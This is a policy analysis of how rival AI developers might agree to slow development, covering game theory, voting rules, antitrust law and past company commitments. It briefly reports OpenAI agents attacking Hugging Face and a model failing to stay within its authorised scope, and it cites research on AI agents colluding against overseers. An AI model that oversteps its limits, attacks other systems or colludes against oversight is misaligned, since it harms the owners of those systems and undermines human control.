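At a risk of 60 percent, both developers do better if a sanction keeps them developing safely. At 10 percent, the same sanction lowers their payoffs from 0.68 to 0.50. In this model, sanctions on all unsafe development reduce welfare whenever the risk is below 33 percent. The cutoff depends on the details of the race and is about 13 percent in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). A regulator would have to know whether the risk was above or below the cutoff.

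Han and colleagues avoid this problem by letting developers choose whether to promise to develop safely. A promise takes effect only if both sides make it, and only developers who break one are sanctioned, which slows them down. At low risk, most developers in the simulations decline to promise and develop fast. At intermediate risk, the most successful developers promise, keep their word and punish partners who cheat. If a partner refuses to promise, they develop unsafely too, so refusing brings no advantage. Sanctions by an outside institution give similar results.

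The punishment must slow the violator much more than the punisher. In one case, it cuts the violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the violator falls behind. If it slows both by the same amount, the punisher's speed falls to zero, and some violators survive.

The welfare result applies poorly to catastrophic AI because the model counts only the developers' own earnings as welfare and assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also harmed rivals and the public, a 10 percent risk could easily justify sanctions, and letting developers opt out would be much harder to defend.

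### "I pause if the others do"

The successful developers in Han and colleagues' model make a **conditional commitment** to act safely if their partner promises to do the same. When such promises are informal, developers may all wait for someone else to commit first. An **assurance contract** solves this by having each developer sign a pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed.

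If both sides in the payoff table race unless both sign, refusing to sign guarantees a race. Neither side therefore loses by signing, as long as both keep the agreement. The contract doesn't ensure that they will, because each can still gain by racing secretly.

If a contract among five developers takes effect only when all five sign, any one of them can block it. If four signatures are enough, each developer may hope that the other four sign, so that it can race while they pause. A company can easily show that it has signed, but it has to let inspectors in to show that it is complying.

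**Program equilibrium**, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, removes the later temptation as well. Each party submits a procedure that reads the other's procedure and then chooses an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other procedure is identical to itself and otherwise defects.

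If both sides in the payoff table submit CliqueBot, both pause and get 2.5. A side that submits anything else faces an opponent that races, and gets at most 1.0. Mutual pausing is therefore an equilibrium even if they play only once and nobody collects a fine. Mutual racing is also still an equilibrium, because if both sides submit procedures that always race, neither gains by changing its own.

CliqueBot is fragile because it refuses to cooperate with a procedure that does the same thing but is written differently. DupocBot instead cooperates if it can find a proof, up to a certain length, that the other procedure will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though this looks circular because each copy's cooperation depends on the other's.

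Duclaux and colleagues also study procedures that see only partial information about each other, and find in experiments that more transparency supports more cooperation. This is bad news in their setting, where the worry is that AI agents will collude against their overseers, but it is encouraging for a pacing agreement. The calculation for inspectors applies here too. A side is deterred from secretly submitting a racing procedure if the other side would detect it at least 32 percent of the time, provided that honest procedures are never mistaken for racing ones.

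Tennenholtz's idea can in principle cover company bylaws as well as software. A company could publish a rule that it will pause when certain competitors do, and let evaluators check its systems and decisions against the rule. But it would struggle to prove that it will follow the rule, because directors interpret bylaws and can amend them, whereas a submitted program cannot change after its rival has read it. The company could make its commitment more credible by giving an independent custodian control of its largest computing clusters, with instructions to suspend training when the conditions are met. Rivals would then need to inspect the custodian's instructions and check that the company had no other clusters, but they would not need to read its research or private plans.

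## Can rivals choose common limits by a vote that none can manipulate?

A custodian who can suspend training still needs a rule for when to do it, and rivals with different strengths will want different rules. The payoff table leaves out this choice because its only options are pausing and racing. Real parties would first have to agree on how strict the limit should be and how to measure it. **Social choice theory** studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, and its best-known results show limits on what any voting rule can do.

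### When every option loses to another

Suppose three developers are choosing between a government licence for each new model, a cap on computing power, and voluntary audits. Developer A has a large legal department and can get a licence more easily than its rivals. B trains its models on unusually few chips, so it favours a cap, but it would struggle to afford a licence. C owns the most chips, so a cap is its last choice.

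| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Licence | Cap | Audits |
| **B** | Cap | Audits | Licence |
| **C** | Audits | Licence | Cap |

A and C prefer the licence to the cap, A and B prefer the cap to audits, and B and C prefer audits to the licence. Whichever option they adopt, two of the three developers would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. If the developers vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the result.

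The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He looked for a procedure that turns the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists his conditions in their modern form:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure works for any combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
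- **Weak Pareto:** if every member prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- **Nondictatorship:** there is no member whose preferences the group must always follow.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

With more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. The procedures Arrow considered use only each member's ranking of the options, not the strength of its preferences. Developers might find a compromise if they could prove how much each option was worth to them, but each would have a reason to exaggerate.

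The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's ties need not be consistent with one another, the only procedures added are what he called liberum veto oligarchies. In these, each member of some inner group can stop the whole group from preferring one option to another. If all three developers have that veto, the licence, the cap and the audits tie.

A voting rule is **strategy-proof** if an honest vote is always each member's best choice, whatever the others do. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a second theorem, that every strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship if members may rank the options in any strict order and at least three options can win (Maskin and Sjostrom, *Implementation Theory*, 2002).

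In the example, suppose the developers vote first between the licence and the cap, and then between the winner and audits. If all vote honestly, audits, A's last choice, win. If A instead votes for the cap, its second choice, in the first round, the cap wins both rounds. Any other rule that isn't a dictatorship would also let some developer gain by voting dishonestly under some set of rankings, though perhaps not this one. Jean-Charles de Borda, who invented a rule that awards points for each place in a ranking, knew it had this weakness and meant it only for "honest men".

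A majority vote between two options is strategy-proof. But somebody has to pick the two, and in a cycle that decides the outcome.

### Voting on a single number

Both theorems assume that members might rank the options in any order. Preferences about a single number are often more regular. Suppose five developers are voting on a common speed limit, and their favourites are 20, 40, 50, 70 and 90 percent of full speed. Their preferences are **single-peaked** if each developer likes limits less the further they are above or below its favourite.

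Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, the median favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. Here the median is 50. The developers that want 20, 40 and 50 vote for it over any higher limit, and those that want 50, 70 and 90 vote for it over any lower one.

No developer gains by misreporting under the median rule. The developer that wants 90 can claim 100, but the median stays at 50. If it claims 30, the median falls to 40, which it likes even less. Averaging the reports works much worse, because developers can gain by exaggerating. Honest reports give an average of 54, and the developer that wants 90 can raise it to 56 by claiming 100. The others can misreport too. If reports must lie between 0 and 100, then in equilibrium the two developers that want the lowest limits claim 0, the two that want the highest claim 100, and only the middle one reports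 honestly. The average is then 50, the same as the median in this case, but four of the five reports are false.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified every rule of this kind that treats voters alike, depends only on their favourites, is strategy-proof and never picks a limit that they would all agree to change. Each rule takes the median of the voters' ballots and some fixed ballots, which are always fewer than the voters. With two fixed ballots at 0, the five developers get a limit of 40. With four, they get 20, the limit favoured by the most cautious developer. A group can therefore build in as much caution as it likes by fixing extra ballots before the vote, without giving anyone a reason to lie.

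This solution depends on the shape of the voters' preferences, and one unusual voter can undo it. Suppose three developers are choosing between limits of 20, 50 and 100. The first wants the lowest limit possible, so it prefers 20, then 50, then 100. The second prefers 50, then 100, then 20. The third thinks a moderate slowdown would cost it money without making anyone safer, so it prefers 100, then 20, then 50. A majority then prefers 20 to 50, 50 to 100, and 100 to 20, which is the same cycle as before.

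An agreement also has more than one term, and Moulin left the case of two dimensions open. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) covers several dimensions when preferences are separable, meaning that a voter's favourite on one question does not depend on the answer to another. Pacing fits this condition poorly. A developer might accept a limit of 40 with strict inspections but want 80 without them, because it would then expect its rivals to cheat.

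### Honest votes and broken limits

Even a vote that no one can manipulate only sets a limit and doesn't enforce it. The developer that wants 90 has no reason to lie when it votes, but once the limit is 50, it can gain by secretly going faster. More cautious developers may be tempted too. In Gan's payoff table, both sides would vote for a mutual pause and then have a reason to break it.

The chance to cheat also changes how developers vote. Under the median rule, developers can't gain by lying about the limit they want, because the limit applies to everyone who votes on it. But a developer that plans to ignore the limit wants it to be as low as possible for its rivals. If the developer that wants a limit of 90 votes for 0 and then races in secret, the others face a limit of 40 instead of 50.

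The economist Eric Maskin's theory of **implementation** starts with a social choice rule, which picks the best outcomes for each possible set of preferences. The designer doesn't know the parties' preferences, so it sets up a mechanism in which each party sends a message and the messages together determine the outcome. The mechanism implements the rule in Nash equilibrium if, whatever the preferences are, its equilibria produce the outcomes the rule picks and no others. A plain median vote fails this test. If all five developers vote for 90, none can move the median alone, so this is an equilibrium even though four of them want a lower limit.

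Maskin's first theorem is that a rule can be implemented only if it is **monotonic**. A monotonic rule that picks an option must still pick it after preferences change, as long as the option hasn't fallen behind any other in anyone's ranking. This is necessary because a party that had nothing to gain by changing its message still has nothing to gain, so the old equilibrium survives.

Borda's rule fails this condition. Suppose five developers each give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank the licence first, audits second and the cap third, while the other two rank the cap first, audits second and the licence third. The licence wins with 6 points, ahead of audits with 5 and the cap with 4. If the first three instead rank the cap second and audits third, the cap wins with 7 points, although no developer ranks the licence lower than before. So no mechanism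 can implement Borda's rule in Nash equilibrium if developers may hold any ranking.

The second theorem shows that, with at least three parties, every monotonic rule that also has **no veto power** can be implemented by some mechanism. A rule has no veto power if it picks an option whenever all parties, or all but one, rank it first. The median rule meets both conditions when preferences are single-peaked.

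In Maskin's mechanism, each party reports everybody's preferences. If the reports agree, the outcome is one that the rule picks for those preferences. If a single party dissents, it can change the outcome only to one that it would like no better, according to the preferences the others reported for it. It therefore gains by dissenting only if the others reported its preferences incorrectly. The mechanism assumes that the parties know one another's preferences even though the designer does not, which is a strong assumption for companies that guard their plans.

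The theorem does not remove the cycle, either. Maskin and Sjostrom note that if any strict ranking of the options is possible, a monotonic rule that always picks a single winner from three or more options must be a dictatorship. Maskin's mechanism can implement a looser rule that excludes only options that everyone ranks below the same alternative, but this rule excludes none of the three options here (the licence, the cap and the audits).

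### The authority behind the mechanism

Maskin's theorems on "implementation" assume that the outcome takes effect once the participants have sent their messages, as if an authority imposed it. They do not explain how to enforce it. To impose a speed limit, that authority would need control of the developers' data centres. Without such control, the developers would have to vote on whole agreements, each with enough inspections and penalties to make keeping to its limit every developer's best choice.

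Maskin and Sjostrom also consider parties that can abandon the mechanism. These parties can agree to drop a punishment that everyone dislikes, which is also the weakness of the grim trigger. An authority may likewise abandon its own rules if carrying them out would produce a result it doesn't want.

These difficulties are worst with two parties. When their reports conflict, it may be impossible to tell which one is lying, and if they then renegotiate, it is hard to punish one without rewarding the other. A third party can help by collecting a penalty from both. An agreement between only the United States and China would lack this option unless the two countries brought in an outsider to receive the money.

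*Safe Implementation* (2023) also requires that even deviations have acceptable outcomes. For a pacing agreement, this would rule out a mechanism in which one mistaken report leads to an all-out race.

### Voting with no authority at all

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, assume that no authority enforces the vote and ask which voting rules members would still obey. Members vote repeatedly on joint measures, each of which works only if everyone carries it out. No member knows in advance which side of a future issue it will be on.

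Suppose a measure brings each of five members a benefit of 1. Carrying it out costs 0.5 to a member that favours it and 1.6 to one that opposes it, and each member is equally likely to favour or oppose it. The group gains 0.3 in total if three members are in favour but would lose 0.8 if only two were, so a simple majority is the best rule.

An outvoted member loses 0.6 by complying, so it complies only if future cooperation is worth more. It must give the next round a weight of at least 0.88, by Maggi and Morelli's formula. If members are less patient, the best rule they will obey is unanimity, which is worth only a fifth as much to them. Requiring four votes would not help, because an outvoted member would have the same reason to defect and less future benefit to lose.

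Members that often agree can sustain majority rule more easily, because their relationship is worth more to them. If all five share the same view on half of the issues, the required weight falls to about 0.79. When issues differ in importance, Maggi and Morelli find that moderately patient members do best with unanimity on high-stakes issues and majority rule on low-stakes ones. Developers might decide by majority how to count computing power, but require unanimity to lower the limit.

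A unanimous vote is self-enforcing in this model because defecting would only wreck a measure that the defector favours. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a unanimous vote needs enforcement.

### Who gets a vote?

Arrow's framework assumes a fixed set of voters, but the choice of voters can matter as much as the voting rule. If only the three fastest of the five developers vote, the median rises from 50 to 70. If all five vote along with two representatives of the public who want a limit of 10, the median falls from 50 to 40. The developer that wants 90 could also split off two subsidiaries that vote as it does, which would raise the median to 70 even if every voter is honest.

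Companies know the technology and would have to carry out the decision, but a vote among them would not account for the danger to everyone else. Governments can compel companies and claim to represent the public, though a government may side with its own leading developer. Giving the public separate seats would address this, but someone would have to decide how many, and the developers would have a stake in that decision.

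Equal votes are not always the easiest to sustain, although Maggi and Morelli find that they are when members are alike. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) derives voting weights for a self-enforcing organisation, and in some cases these resemble the distribution of power in the United Nations. In this model, the best arrangement gives votes to only some of the countries for a large range of discount factors.

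Little or no published work applies social choice theory to agreements among AI developers. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the theory to study which options a society should tolerate, including which outputs an AI system may produce. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies it to decisions made while building a model. Neither covers agreements between rival companies. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) comes a little closer. It studies how to combine the ranges people find acceptable into a common standard, and it mentions limits on military spending under a defence treaty as a possible application.

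In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) discusses who should decide when to raise an international limit on computing power, but does not use social choice theory. He considers a council of experts, but warns that states may see it as a threat to their sovereignty. He recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions for raising the limit, subject to the signatories' approval. If the signatories can't agree within five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. As a fallback, a chosen subset of signatories could decide.

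When decisions must be unanimous, the default outcome matters most. If the limit lapses unless all signatories extend it, a state that wants to race can end it by refusing. If the limit stays until all agree to lift it, the most cautious state can keep it in place, as long as the others do not leave.

### Leaving as a veto

Jackson and Palfrey's *Voluntary Implementation* studies mechanisms whose outcomes the parties are free to reject. In one version, a rejected outcome is replaced by one that leaves every party at least as well off as it would be on its own. In the other, the parties play again whenever one of them vetoes the outcome. The freedom to reject outcomes can make some rules impossible to implement, including, in the first version, one that picks competitive market outcomes.

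In the speed-limit example, suppose the developer that wants 90 is also the leader, and would rather leave than accept a limit below 60. If the others insist on 50, they will restrain only themselves, so they may have to settle for 60. But only the leader knows the lowest limit it would accept, and it can claim that it would leave at anything below 80. The option to leave therefore gives developers a reason to lie about their minimum, even though the median rule gives them no reason to lie about their favourite limit.

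The others can ignore the leader's threat to leave if leaving would hurt the leader too, as it does in Gan's table when a departure starts a race. A developer with a long lead may expect to do much better in a race than either side does in that table, which would make its threat more credible. A national law could stop companies under its jurisdiction from leaving, but a foreign developer could still stay out.

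## Can companies bind themselves under present law, and have they kept past promises?

In the United States, rival AI companies could be sued for agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and a joint decision by competitors to produce less is a classic example. In the models so far, companies can make any deal they can enforce. But in practice, companies that want to slow down together have to choose between a formal agreement, which may be illegal, and informal promises, which their rivals may not believe.

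### An agreement to produce less

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the **rule of reason**, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal **per se**, whatever the justification. Felstead explains that a coordinated pause could easily count as a limit on output, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

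Even under the rule of reason, a court might find a pause unlawful. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public, so defendants can't argue that their industry is too dangerous for it. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any deal, but companies can't count on that.

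The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead goes through the versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| **Each developer decides alone** | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Each developer contracts separately with a shared auditor** | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| **Developers commit to one another** | High, and possibly illegal per se |
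| **A statute requires it** | Mostly gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Unless Congress acts, the legally safest form of pause is the weakest. The commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause enforceable would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. And a court would not enforce a contract it found to be an illegal restraint of trade, so a company might be unable to sue a rival successfully for breach.

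This risk can be costly for a company, because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case collect three times their losses. Suppose developers face the payoffs in Gan's table and a pause costs each developer's customers 1.0. A developer that lost in court would owe 3.0, so with an even chance of losing, its expected cost is 1.5. That equals its gain from pausing together (2.5) instead of racing (1.0), so none of the gain would be left to spend on inspections.

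One legal advantage of self-enforcing arrangements is that they don't need a contract. If each company slows down because of how it expects the others to respond, the companies may never have agreed to anything. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone does not prove an agreement. But companies that want to coordinate this way have to tell one another what they will do and show that they have done it, and every such exchange makes the arrangement look more like an agreement.

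### The suit against four developers

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first pacing essay, four paying subscribers to AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) and Google in federal court in San Francisco. They want to represent others in a class action, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and that his rivals publicly accepted it the same day, according to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). Musk had shared the essay with the comment "Dario is right", and Altman and Hassabis had also said they agreed.

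If a court accepted this theory, any developer would take a risk by saying publicly that it would slow down if its rivals did. Anthropic had already written in June that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Assurance contracts are based on conditional promises of this kind.

The plaintiffs have a difficult case, though. Agreeing with an essay differs from agreeing to a date or a rate of progress, and the companies kept releasing products. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Subscribers would also struggle to show what they had lost. The Legal 500 described the suit as undecided on 19 November.

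### The fight over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together. Earlier in the year, senators had also sought a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). There were still no new laws by early December, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios.

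The administration has been hostile. Soon after the September essay, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson made an accusation similar to "moat-digging", which means protecting a business from competitors. Speaking for himself, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse.

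David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, attacked Amodei's plan for legislation on similar grounds. He called it regulatory capture, arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but businesses that build many small custom models cannot.

These critics are right that incumbents could benefit, but the pause itself would give them little protection if only the leading developers slowed down, because newcomers could catch up more easily. Expensive audits and licences could protect incumbents, particularly if small companies had to meet the same requirements. A law could reduce that risk by exempting developers who use less than a set amount of computing power, although safety advocates point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

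Other critics think companies can already do most of what they need to. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Álvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, and Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, also say that companies need no exemption to collaborate on safety. American antitrust authorities have long accepted that competitors may share information about cybersecurity threats. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

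When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce polled antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most respondents opposed an exemption. One respondent pointed out that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many did want government guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Such letters would give companies some reassurance, but they don't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

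Much of this disagreement comes from confusing cooperation on safety with agreements to slow or stop development. According to The Legal 500, Miller's law firm, Vinson & Elkins, considers joint testing and sharing threat information lawful, but calls the rule of reason a fragile basis for a pact to slow innovation. So Kanter and Bedoya can be right that companies are allowed to compare safety tests, while Felstead is right that they might be unable to agree to stop training.

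The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the existing law that comes closest to protecting agreements among developers from antitrust liability. It guarantees that courts will judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason, and if the members notify the government, they owe a successful plaintiff only actual damages instead of triple damages. The law firm Holland & Knight describes this protection as partial. It could cover a laboratory in which several developers study AI safety together, but the Act's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a pause would.

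Companies can, however, jointly ask Congress to slow them all down. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961, even when the companies would profit from the law they want. This gives Altman and Amodei another reason to ask for legislation, besides wanting to bind their rivals. Informal encouragement from the White House would not protect an agreement among the companies to slow down. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court upheld their convictions.

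A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses takes over in January 2027 and may consider the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan is reworking. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Those requirements would help detect a breach of a speed limit, but someone would still have to enact the limit.

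### What binds a developer today?

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** on the capabilities and behaviour of its models, including controls to stop them hacking other systems.
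- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** that assesses the same controls independently.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from everyone involved.

The companies also promise to meet to set standards, and they accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. But the accord does not limit speed. It names no common auditor or shared testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

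Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord is voluntary. It creates no legal duties or penalties, and it gives nobody the power to punish a company that ignores it. Zachary Basu of Axios summed up its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Participation is high, with six competitors signed on, but they had little reason to refuse. The accord might help detect unsafe practices if the auditors are good. The companies received no antitrust immunity for the meetings it asks them to hold.

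State and European laws have more force, but they don't limit speed either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If the state had a 32 percent chance of catching a violation, the maximum fine would deter only developers that expected to gain less than $320,000 from the violation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, which is large enough to affect decisions about safety testing, though perhaps not to make the company give up the lead.

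Fines for breaking a published promise also give companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He worries that a company can write one document to comply with the law and use another "for real". A company has a motive to do this because it can be punished for falling short of the legal document but not of its own more ambitious one.

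Laws against deception apply to other public promises. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and has often done so against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A developer that advertised a pause while secretly training a model could face a similar case. Investors can also sue Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November, if it misleads them.

These laws punish companies for lying about what they do, but they do not generally stop a company from announcing that it has changed its mind. A developer that sincerely promises to pause deceives nobody if it later withdraws openly and starts racing.

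### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Because so little binds companies, rivals must judge them partly by their past behavior. A kept promise is good evidence only if the company had a reason to break it. In Gan's table, a side that has promised to pause gains 0.7 by racing, whereas publishing a safety document takes a company very little effort and may bring it praise.

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from the leading AI companies, including promises to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score how well 16 companies had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, the average was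 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company with excellent security that kept quiet about it would also score zero. There is some justification for keeping security secret, but a promise that nobody can check does little to help a rival decide whether to slow down. The companies that did well mostly kept promises that required little sacrifice, since a developer has its own reasons to test a product before selling it.

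At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies at the end of 2025. Publishing a framework was again fairly easy, but several signatories did not do it. In the Seoul text, companies also made a much more demanding promise, not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards can't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it could move them if the promise became inconvenient.

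### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had made a demanding promise of this kind in 2023, before the Seoul summit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals were doing.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause when it lacked adequate safeguards if it also lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, the leading team likewise takes only as much care as its lead allows.

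Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a company revising a promise under competition. Anthropic had strong reasons to value its reputation for caution, yet the pledge lasted less than three years. To its credit, the company announced the change instead of quietly breaking its word, and pausing alone might not have made anyone safer if it had handed the lead to a careless rival. But rivals now know that a company can drop an unconditional promise to pause when keeping it would hurt the company, and no law penalised Anthropic for doing so.

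The conditional version that Anthropic offered in June is easier to keep because it applies only if other developers also slow down, but that condition also makes it easier for Anthropic never to act on it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse to slow down.

### Pauses that companies began alone

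After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and slowed other development. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and that it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Later that month, it paused training and testing of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

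The August pause probably hurt OpenAI somewhat, but two weeks did little to keep its flagship off the market. Shelving the release was a greater sacrifice, since the product was finished and customers would have paid for it. Both are weak evidence that a company would keep a promise to rivals, because a company whose agents keep escaping has its own reasons to stop and fix them, including lawsuits and angry customers. The pauses show that a developer will slow down when it sees a danger to itself, which is easier than slowing down for a danger that falls mostly on others.

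Anthropic's delay is more deliberate. Amodei says the company moved pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January without any incident prompting it. The company used the time to improve security and alignment. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

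Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to continue. It kept releasing products that earn money now, including two more new models on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day the delay became news, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

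But the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, is better evidence for the delay than Amodei's essay. In it, Anthropic said it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. It listed this among the risks to investors, where a false statement could have legal consequences. For this reason even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The delay therefore looks like costly restraint, but outsiders can't tell how much it cost, and Anthropic never promised its rivals that it would delay.

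Amodei also gives an earlier example. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a large part of its several-month lead. If so, this was a far larger sacrifice than a six-week delay. Amodei argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or some of its lead for its mission. The case for trusting the company would be stronger if someone other than its chief executive had measured these losses.

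The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones appears to be a small burden by comparison. Work on alignment, security and safety can continue during the wait, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as that work and what counts as capabilities research. A team can also plan around a wait of known length. If Anthropic keeps this promise, rivals can learn something about its procedures, but not much about whether it would keep a promise to wait 90 days.

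### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic took about a month to act on Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work. METR's researchers have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

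METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture remain off limits. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the risks from biological and chemical weapons, can carry out only narrow investigations and needs permission to publish.

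Anthropic therefore kept the promise quickly, but with conditions that the original announcement did not mention. These rights came out of hard bargaining. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more flexible as talks went on. Mowshowitz argues that neither company is delivering the full employee-like access it promised. The bargaining suggests that openness harms these companies' interests, though much less than a long pause would, since evaluators don't stop anyone from training a model.

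OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The evaluators' independence remains a problem because both companies choose their own. A company that dislikes its evaluators' reports could look for more agreeable evaluators, unless a law or a binding contract prevented it.

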